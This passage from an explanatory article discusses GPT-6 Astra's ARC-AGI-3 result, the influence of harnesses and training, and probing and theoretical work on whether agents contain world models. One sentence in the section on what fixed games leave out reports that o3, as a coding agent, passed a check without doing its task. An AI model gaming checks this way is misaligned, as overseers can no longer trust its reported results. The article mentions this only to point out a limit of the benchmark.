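| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
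| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%.

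TNW is right that the score describes a model and harness together, but the adapter contains no information about the games. It only gives the model continuity between turns. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. It could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them, and it began to lose the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

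This explanation could also account for an odd result in the Standard harness, where Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with reasoning turned off. With reasoning off, Astra may have done more of its thinking in its replies, which the harness keeps, instead of in private reasoning, which the harness discards.

Memory can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5.6 Sol got the same kind of help and still reached only 38.3%, on easier games. Much of the gap between 38.3% and 99.9% must therefore come from the model.

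Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply to OpenAI that a standardised setup makes comparisons between models fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. For comparing models with people, though, the Provider Adapter seems closer to equal conditions, since the human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next.

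Some harnesses supply a method of investigation as well as memory. The harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. The models still had to find the rules themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness. If a game scored below 80, the harness replayed it with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, which raised the overall score somewhat. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar agent that uses a compressed open-weight model running on a single graphics card. The agent keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, and it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

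A harness can also contain the answers. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, a test by the software company Agno, a Gemini Flash model scored 37% on its own and 96% with notes from GPT-5.6, which had already learned the games. The higher score shows that Gemini Flash could apply rules that GPT-5.6 had discovered.

Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its own history with Python. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% with the harness on a version of one public game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on another game, bp35. The Foundation concluded that the model could read the grids, and that a harness that works on some games may not help on others. By September, Astra was writing tools of this kind for itself. In the spring, momom2 had predicted that the benchmark would become easy once developers trained models to write their own tools.

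### Could training on similar games explain it?

A reader commenting at The Algorithmic Bridge argued in July that such benchmarks are always beaten in the same way, by creating a large set of similar games and training a model on them. The Foundation's technical report describes how a developer could do this by having a model repeatedly invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, producing millions of examples. The official leaderboard is meant for systems that have had no special preparation, but testing a model through a public interface doesn't reveal what it was trained on.

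Astra is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. The test games were private, though there is a small risk of a leak when the Foundation sends them to a commercial model. More importantly, Astra scored 37 points less when it had to rely on notes instead of keeping its reasoning. An agent that already knew a solution could recall it on any turn without that reasoning, so the drop suggests that Astra was learning the games as it played.

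Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. It wouldn't reveal the rules of a new game, but it could teach a model to test each key once, to look for a target pattern in a corner, and to expect a new rule on every level. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't cover which games the model trained on. Even if Astra learned to play this way, it still had to discover the rules and goal of each private game, and the human testers had presumably played games before too. It isn't known how far the skill extends. Li and colleagues' question-asking model transferred little of what it had learned to a type of task missing from its training. An equivalent test here would need a model known not to have trained on such games.

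### What fixed games leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and TNW quotes Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The Foundation's reason is that the games are narrow, since they are deterministic and have closed-ended rules and goals.

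In a deterministic game, one trial often shows what an action does in a given situation. Unlike the models in Karim and Keon's protein laboratory, the player never has to decide whether a result was a fluke. An agent could therefore score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still handle noisy evidence badly.

The games also can't distinguish an agent that does its task from one that only satisfies a check, because winning a level is both the task and the check. A coding agent can pass a check without doing its task, as o3 did. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that an agent can find out what a game rewards, but it is no evidence that the agent would work out, or care about, what a person meant by a request.

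The goal also never changes once the player has found it. A designer could change the win condition halfway through a game while keeping the screen and controls the same. An agent acting from habit would keep completing the old pattern, while one tracking the goal should notice that the level hadn't ended and start investigating again. The number of actions it took before investigating again would itself be a useful measure.

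According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Its tasks will target a different gap by requiring an agent to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones.

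## Looking inside an agent in a grid maze

ARC Prize could read the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote to itself, but not its activations, because OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights. In 2025, OpenAI released the weights of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, which Arghal and colleagues used to look for something like a map inside an agent. Their agent moves through fully visible mazes, and its instructions state the goal. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been correct if the maze had matched the map that the researchers recovered from its activations. They conclude that many of its failures came from a faulty picture of the maze, not from a lack of goal-directedness. Whether the agent was using that map is much less certain.

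### Comparing every move with the shortest route

The mazes are square grids, 7 to 15 cells wide, with one text symbol per cell. They range from empty rooms to dense mazes with no loops. The model is instructed to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step it receives the current grid, reasons, and chooses up, down, left or right. It attempted each of 300 mazes ten times.

A standard search algorithm, A*, finds the shortest routes from any cell to the goal, and a move counts as correct if it begins one of them. If the goal is three cells to the right and two cells up, with no walls between, "right" and "up" are both correct. In a maze with no loops, only one of the four moves is correct from each cell, so choosing at random would score 25%.

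The agent made no mistakes in the empty rooms and chose the right move about two thirds of the time in the densest mazes. Its accuracy fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 79% in the largest. These results fit both an agent that pursues the goal with limited ability and one that simply heads towards the goal, since the second would also be perfect in an empty room and do worse as walls forced it to take detours.

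Reflecting, rotating or transposing the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the agent's success or accuracy. The smallest p-value was 0.18, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in six tries. With 300 pairs of mazes, a strong dependence on orientation would probably have shown up, so the agent wasn't relying on, for example, the goal being in a particular corner.

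These changes all keep the maze in the same format. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the format and found a large effect in other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80% to 86% of mazes five to seven cells wide when it received a list of which cells were connected, but 16% to 34% when it received the mazes as grids of characters. An agent can therefore cope with rotation and still depend on the maze's format.

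### A key that opens nothing

In the maze where a locked door blocks the way, Arghal and colleagues' agent fetched the key in all 100 runs, and almost 99% of its moves were right. This is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the basic mazes provide, because the agent has to go to the key before it goes to the goal.

In the maze with no door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

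The comparison resembles outcome devaluation, because removing the door makes the key useless without changing how it looks, much as lithium chloride makes food pellets worthless to a rat without changing the lever. An agent that collected keys purely out of habit would take the key every time, while a perfectly goal-directed one would ignore it unless it lay on a shortest route. The fall from 100% to 17% puts this agent much closer to the goal-directed one.

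The 75% is less serious than it sounds, because only about 3% of the agent's moves were wrong and a random step often brings an agent closer to the key. For instance, if the key is above and to the right, two of the four directions lead towards it.

In a third maze, the agent could choose between two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers don't report how often the agent took the same route when the key was absent, so it may have preferred that route anyway. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, found that the prompt alone made this model favour some directions before it had reasoned at all.

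The useless-key test also lacks two parts of a proper devaluation experiment. The first is a check that the agent knows the key is worthless. The instructions explain how keys and doors work and stress that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. An agent that reads this may pick up the key as a precaution, or may not notice that there is no door. Either could look like habit, as misunderstandings did in Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' experiment. An experimenter could ask the agent before its first move whether the maze has a door and what the key would do. If the agent answered correctly and still fetched the key, habit would be a better explanation.

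The experiment also lacks a control object. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank their fill before two tests, once of the flavour they had worked for and once of a different flavour. They pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, and a full stomach couldn't explain the difference because they were full both times. The equivalent here would be to replace the key with a useless cup. If the agent went for the cup just as often, its behaviour wouldn't depend on the object being a key.

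### Training a probe to draw a map

GPT-OSS-20B represents each token as a list of 2,880 numbers at every layer. Arghal and colleagues took these numbers, mostly from a middle layer, for the last three tokens before the model starts to reason. Those tokens are formatting markers that contain nothing about the maze, so any information about it in these numbers must have come from the model's processing of the earlier text.

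The method has four steps:

1. Run the agent on many mazes and save the activations.
2. Pair each set of activations with the coordinates of one cell, and with a label for what is there: agent, goal, wall, open floor, or nothing because the cell lies outside the maze.
3. Train a probe to predict the label from the activations and the coordinates.
4. For a new maze, save the activations once and have the probe label every cell in turn. The most probable labels form the decoded map.

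Arghal and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. The linear probe multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The non-linear probe first passes the inputs through 1,024 intermediate units, which lets it combine them in more complicated ways. The non-linear probe labelled about 70% of cells correctly. They report 39% for the linear probe, but their conference poster shows that it reached this only on the largest mazes and scored 20% to 32% on the others.

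They conclude that the model encodes the maze non-linearly. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets such a gap in the same way, but here the design of the probe could explain it. The linear probe adds a score based on the activations to a score based on the coordinates, so the activations change the score for "goal" by the same amount in every cell. The probe therefore cannot represent "the goal is in column 5, and this cell is in column 5", and it would do badly even if the model stored the goal's row and column in the simplest possible form. Training a linear probe to predict the goal's row and column directly would be a fairer test.

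The non-linear probe's 70% should also be compared with a baseline. The mazes have a solid outer wall, which takes up 24 of the 49 cells in a 7-by-7 maze. For an empty room, someone could draw walls around the edge and open floor inside without using any activations, and the map would be wrong only about the agent's cell and the goal's cell.

The positions of the agent and goal are therefore the more important test. The probe correctly labelled the agent's true cell in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on maze size, and the goal's in 83% to 99%. But it also marked many nearby cells. In the largest mazes, only 7% of the cells marked as the goal were correct, so the probe marked about a dozen cells for each actual goal. The single cell it rated most likely was the goal in 80% of the smallest mazes and 20% of the largest. A 15-by-15 maze has 169 cells inside its outer wall, so 20% is far better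 than guessing. The activations evidently contain the approximate positions of the agent and goal.

The probe recognised 67% to 83% of walls. It did worse on walls than on the goal, but no worse than on open floor. These figures include the outer wall, so the probe probably recognised a smaller share of the inner walls, which determine the route.

### Wrong for the maze, right for the map

Suppose the goal is directly to the agent's right, but the decoded map shows it directly below. Moving down would then be a mistake in the true maze, even though it is correct according to the map. To count such moves, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map at every step, placed the agent and goal in their most likely cells, and ran A* on the result.

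| Maze size | Moves right in the true maze | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The 57.9% is the plain average of the last column. The share was 88% in mazes with few walls and 37% in those with no loops.

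The first two columns of percentages count against the idea that the agent was acting on this map, because its moves fit the true maze at least as well at every size. In the smallest mazes, about 27 of every 1,000 moves were wrong in the true maze, and 13 of those were right on the map. But 99 were wrong on the map, and about 85 of those were right in the true maze. If the agent was following the map, it is hard to explain why it so often made moves that were wrong on the map but right in the true maze. In the largest mazes, the two kinds of mismatch are about equally common, with 128 moves per 1,000 right only on the map and 130 right only in the true maze.

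The researchers suggest that the map fits less well because they reduced a blurred position to a single cell. On their poster, the fit improves when they allow several possible positions for the agent and goal. However, the more positions they allow, the more moves count as right, and in their paper they call one version of this approach "rather loose". A simpler explanation is that the probe reads the activations before the model reasons, and while reasoning the model can look back at the maze itself, so it may never need the blurred copy.

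The 57.9% also lacks a comparison with chance. In open areas, two of the four moves are often right on any map, so some of the agent's errors would count as correct moves even on a badly wrong map. To get a baseline, an experimenter could shift the agent and goal on the true map by the probe's typical error, in random directions, and count how many errors would then be correct. Only the amount by which 57.9% exceeds that baseline would support the claim that the agent had this particular mistaken picture.

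### Errors despite knowing the facts

Okcu and colleagues studied the same model in a single 9-by-9 maze with a key and a door. In 15 situations, they compared probes with asking the model directly whether a neighbouring cell was a wall. The model's answers were always right, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. In three cases where the agent had walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. A wrong map therefore doesn't explain those three errors well, although the model may have worked out the answer only when asked.

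They also tracked how the agent's preferred move and its answers to six such questions changed as it reasoned. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a right move to a wrong one, all six answers stayed correct.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, found a similar pattern in newer systems. They collected 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, web browsing and other settings, and asked each system for the next action and, separately, for facts about the situation. GPT-6.1 Sol got every fact right in 85% of the situations where it chose a wrong action, partly because it seldom got any facts wrong. It chose a wrong action in 30% of the situations where it got a fact wrong, compared with about 10% of the situations where it got them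 all right. So misreading a situation makes a wrong action more likely but explains only a small share of the wrong actions.

The questions may not have covered every fact the decision required. On household tasks, a fast model called JEV was 16 points more accurate when told its next sub-goal, while no set of facts added more than 5 points. JEV apparently needed more help with what to aim for next than with the state of the house.

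### Decoding a plan

Arghal and colleagues trained another decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicts all ten at once, so it can't use its prediction of one move to predict the next.

| | Next move right | Next four moves all right |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 40% | 13% |
| After reasoning | 54% | 9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 0.4% |

During reasoning, the decoded map's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of goals decoded correctly fell from 83% to 56%. The researchers interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the maze towards choosing the next move.

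The decoder may have predicted the agent's moves without using a plan in the activations. If the activations give the rough positions of the agent and goal, the decoder can predict that the agent will head towards the goal and often keep going in a straight line. This is possible even when it predicts all ten moves at once. It would be useful to train the same decoder on only the true positions of the agent and goal. If the decoder did better with the activations, they would contain more than positions.

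The loss of the map after reasoning is also hard to interpret. The probe reads the last three tokens before the answer, which typically came about 1,500 tokens after the prompt in Okcu and colleagues' maze. The model can still attend to the maze and to its own reasoning, so it does not need to keep a map in those three tokens.

The 54% probably understates how much information the model has at that point. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at intervals and made it answer immediately. At the last interruption, its answer always matched the move it went on to make, and it had typically settled on that move about halfway through its reasoning. A decoder that predicts such a move only half the time is missing information that the model can use, so a low decoder score is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

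### Does the probe read the map or work it out?

*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that is computable from the model's input. The probe's success may then reflect its own calculations more than the model's. Some studies, including *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), use only linear probes for this reason.

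The usual safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train an identical probe on shuffled or random labels. If the control probe also does well, the original probe's success means little. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control probes stayed at 50% on a yes/no task where the probes trained on real labels were almost perfect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a two-layer probe with 1,024 intermediate units, the same number as in the maze study, to look for the colours of objects in six models. The right colour was among the probe's top ten answers 82% to 88% of the time, but the control probe did at least as well on every model.

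Arghal and colleagues report no such control. Their result for the positions of the agent and goal is still fairly convincing, because a decoder needs little calculation to read out a position, and the formatting markers would contain no information about it unless the model had put it there. Their result for the plan is more doubtful, because a decoder can work out a likely route from those two positions.

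Even a probe that only reads what the model has encoded may pick up what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing. Calling the decoded map a belief implies that it helps determine what the agent does, and testing that requires an intervention.

### Swapping activations between mazes

Arghal and colleagues tried one, called activation patching:

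1. Take a 7-by-7 maze and make a copy in which the agent or the goal is somewhere else, so that the two mazes have no correct move in common. Use only pairs in which the agent moves correctly in both.
2. Run the model on the copy and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original, but replace some of its activations with the saved ones.
4. See whether the agent now makes a different move.

Replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, which covered three layers and four places in the text, including the exact place where the probe had read the map. Replacing the activations in all layers at once always changed the move. In a control where both mazes called for the same move, it stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so the replacement hadn't simply disrupted the model.

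The all-layer result is less informative than it looks, because replacing every trace of one maze with another is close to showing the model a different maze. The single-layer result shows that the map at the probed location isn't enough to determine the move, but the map could still play a part. The model may store the same information in several layers, so changing one copy would leave the others intact. The researchers favour this explanation, although the experiment is also compatible with the model never using the map.

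Interventions on a single layer can work in other models. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) trained small models on walks through grids and found that a circuit in one layer updates the position. Researchers have also changed the moves of Othello-GPT, a model trained on a board game, by editing its internal representation of the board.

Changing GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning redirects the agent much more often than changing its activations. Okcu and colleagues pushed the activations towards a chosen move, but this succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same strength. Replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens in one layer redirected the agent in at most 21% of cases. They also added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the agent's second choice was correct, and made it answer immediately. The agent then switched every time when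 it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and in 62.5% of cases when it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the move in only about 10% of cases.

This suggests that the agent relies heavily on its written reasoning when it chooses a move. Worryingly, it may also check that reasoning poorly, since the maze was still visible and hadn't changed. But the agent was forced to answer before it had a chance to notice a contradiction. Letting it continue reasoning after the false sentence would show whether it corrects the mistake.

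Interventions could also help explain why the useless key attracts the agent. Schulz and Scheuber propose silencing the pathway that links a cue directly to a response in an agent that ignores devaluation. If the agent then stops responding, a habit had been overriding its goal. If it continues, the more likely problem is that it doesn't know well enough which action brings which outcome. The test works only if researchers can separate this pathway from the goal-directed one, and the failed single-layer swaps suggest that this may be difficult in GPT-OSS-20B.

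### How far one small model generalises

All the probing results here come from one model with about 20 billion parameters. Arghal and colleagues ran it at its low reasoning setting because at higher effort it failed to finish reasoning about large, dense mazes, even with 10,000 tokens. A model that can reason for longer might avoid some of these errors, and its remaining errors might have different causes, as the results for GPT-6.1 Sol suggest.

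The researchers also tried mazes in which fog hides each cell until the agent comes near it. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model of 2025, also did all of this except run into walls. The researchers therefore kept to fully visible mazes, where they could more easily tell whether mistakes came from weak ability or a weak goal.

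Newer models such as Astra handle much harder mazes, but researchers outside OpenAI can't probe a model that capable until one is released with open weights.

A maze that the agent can't see all at once would be a better test for an internal map. When the whole maze is in the prompt, the agent can reread it and has little need for a map of its own. If researchers showed each part once and then removed it from the prompt, the agent could find its way back only by using what it had retained. Researchers could then check whether its wrong turns matched errors in the decoded map, and they could rule out rereading as the explanation for its correct turns.

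## Does success require a model of how the task works?

A probe recovered a rough map of the maze from GPT-OSS-20B, but the agent may have chosen its moves without using it. Some researchers think capable agents don't need such maps. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep observing the world instead of representing it. Experimenters have since trained networks that succeed at a task with a badly flawed model of how it works. But a theorem from 2025 shows that an agent that succeeds at enough long and varied goals must contain an accurate model. The experiments don't contradict the theorem, because their networks had much narrower tasks than it requires.

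### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of the squares played in each game. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the moves it predicted were almost always legal.

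Probes could read the contents of the board from the network's activations, which suggests that it had not merely memorised which squares tend to follow which. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that when researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. The network therefore used its representation of the board to predict moves. The maze study could not show this for the map it decoded.

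The first Othello probes had to be non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work if they classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. The linear maze probe may have failed for a similar reason. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

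### Good directions from a bad map

Legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

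They therefore devised two stricter tests and applied them to networks that give driving directions. They turned taxi trips in Manhattan into lists, each with a start, a destination and a compass direction for every step. The map had 4,580 intersections. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

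All three gave valid routes between new pairs of places at least 96% of the time. The first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Probes could also read the current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases. The stricter tests use pairs of partial routes:

- **Compression:** two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination. The network should allow the same continuations after both.
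- **Distinction:** two routes lead to different situations. The network should recognise which continuations are possible in one but not the other.

The researchers also added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let the network continue from there.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
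|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

A compression score of 0.10 means the network treated two equivalent routes alike only about a tenth of the time. The distinction score is the share of real differences it recognised.

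The network trained on random wandering did far better with detours, probably because its training data included all kinds of odd turns and what happens after them. It also had the most training data, but quantity is unlikely to be the main reason. The network trained with varied street lengths was the same size as the shortest-route network and had ten times as many training routes, but it handled detours no better.

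Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's directions, adding a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn without one. The maps contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the rate the networks made them, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors don't explain the false streets.

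However, the map they chose to illustrate this came from the network that handled detours almost perfectly. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always make an agent fragile. One possible reason is that the compression test counts every turn that the network gives a probability above 1%, but the network follows only its most likely turn when it gives directions.

Othello-GPT's results on the same tests depended on its training data. The version trained on randomly generated games did well on both tests and kept making legal moves after the researchers forced unusual ones. The version trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves.

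### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately without knowing what caused them. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns such a law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new systems.

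To find out what the network had learned, they looked at how it generalised from a few examples. A learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another is its inductive bias. Their test has four steps:

1. Make up a quantity that depends only on the true state of a solar system, meaning its masses and the planets' relative positions and velocities.
2. Train a copy of the network to predict this quantity from 100 examples.
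3. Repeat with 100 different quantities.
4. Check whether the copies make similar predictions for solar systems in similar states.

The copies often made different predictions for systems in nearly the same state and similar predictions for systems in very different states.

The researchers then trained the network to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. When a simple method received the true states instead, the same program recovered Newton's law all five times.

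That comparison is slightly unfair, because the simple method was given the masses, while the network had to infer them. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the mass can't be inferred from the orbit. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to vary.

A more basic objection is that the network could make its predictions without Newton's law. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be, so training didn't reward the network for representing forces. The objection helps explain the result but doesn't contradict it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, describes the reason for the failure as still unclear.

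Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and the force on it at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. These models could surely have stated Newton's law, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so they may not have recognised the problem.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct Othello boards. The networks often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They seem to have kept mainly the parts of the board that their task required, but they also kept some extra information. One network judged which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy if it had first learned to predict moves, compared with 75% if it had not.

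### A proof about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the question from the opposite direction. They assume that an agent succeeds at many goals and prove what must follow. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other.
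- Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent always makes the same choice when its history and goal are the same.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a state or taking an action, or a choice between several such sequences. "Repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault" is a goal of this kind.
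- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The last condition is the regret bound, δ, which limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0, the agent must match it. If δ is 0.5 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. An agent can therefore meet the bound even on goals that no agent could reliably achieve.

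Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. The theorem shows that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate improves as the agent gets better (smaller δ) or can handle longer goals (larger n). Repeating the estimate for every action in every state gives a complete predictive model of the environment.

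### Working out a probability from an agent's choices

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a door has two states, open and closed, and the agent has two actions, push and pull. Pulling an open door closes it. Pushing a closed door opens it with probability 0.7 and otherwise does nothing. Pushing an open door or pulling a closed one does nothing. The agent has already learned how the door behaves, and the experimenter wants to recover the 0.7 from the agent's choices.

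The door starts open. The agent must push it ten times from the closed position, closing it again whenever it opens. It can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

- Pull first, and then have the door open more than k times.
- Push first, and then have it open k times or fewer.

The first action commits the agent to one of these outcomes. If k is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect agent pulls. If k is 7, the chance of more than seven openings is 38%, so it pushes. The experimenter tries each value of k and notes where the first action changes. A change at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7.

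The estimate is rough because any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same change. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to about 0.694 to 0.704.

A worse agent gives a less precise answer. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose the less likely outcome as long as that outcome is at least half as likely as the other. With ten pushes, its choice could then change only at 6, 7 or 8. Longer goals can make up for this loss of precision. If an agent is only a tenth as successful as the best possible agent, the theorem guarantees the same precision with 100 pushes as it does for a perfect agent with ten.

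Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For the best-trained agents, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. The method worked even though every agent violated the regret bound by failing some goals completely. But the agents already had an explicit model and used it to plan, so the experiment doesn't show that agents without a built-in model will develop one.

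The proof also relies on unusual goals. When a goal amounts to a bet on how often a door will open, betting well is close to reporting the probability itself, so it is less surprising that an agent that does so must have that information. Richens and colleagues think other, more ordinary sets of tasks would probably also be enough, but they haven't identified them.

"Contains" also has a weak meaning in this theorem. Even a table that listed an action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem if its entries were good enough, because the method uses only the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows.

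### Why the theorem and the experiments agree

The taxi networks had only one kind of goal, reaching a destination. For single-step goals, the theorem's bound is infinite, so it guarantees nothing. A second theorem shows that an agent can achieve immediate outcomes perfectly without containing a model. For example, to open the door on the next move, the agent needs to know only that pushing is more likely to work than pulling.

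A detour is like a longer goal, such as "make two wrong turns and then go to the station". The two networks trained on shortest routes did badly on detours, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an accurate map in them. An agent that had some success with every long sequence of streets and destinations would have to contain the exact map, because each street always leads to the same place and the method recovers such certain outcomes exactly for any δ below 1.

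The theorem doesn't apply to the orbit network because the network takes no actions. The two studies also define a world model differently. Richens and colleagues count anything that predicts the next state accurately, which the orbit network did extremely well. Vafa and colleagues wanted the network to use the state that Newton's laws describe when it learned something new. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem by accurately predicting where everything goes next, without having a concept of force.

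### Do present agents meet the conditions?

Probably no language model agent meets the conditions of Richens and colleagues' result, except perhaps in very small environments. A coding agent sees only a few files at a time, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what their result implies when part of the environment is hidden. Language models also usually choose their actions partly at random. The regret bound is the hardest condition to meet, because δ equals 1 if there is even one goal that the agent never achieves but another agent could.

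GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet the theorem's condition either, because the theorem requires many different goals in the same environment and each level has only one way to win. Astra did write symbolic models of some of the games, which is more direct evidence of a world model than the theorem could provide.

The betting method could still help test such agents. An experimenter could let a language model agent try the door for a while, then give it the either-or goals and see where its choice changes. Unlike a probe, this would work on models whose weights are secret. Comparing the result with the probability the agent states would show whether its words and choices agree.

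### Correct definitions and wrong examples

The theorem assumes success on every goal in a set, but researchers usually test only a few tasks and treat success on them as a sign of broader ability. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will consistently get haikus wrong, so a few good questions can expose the mistake. A model may answer the same questions correctly and still make errors that no person would.

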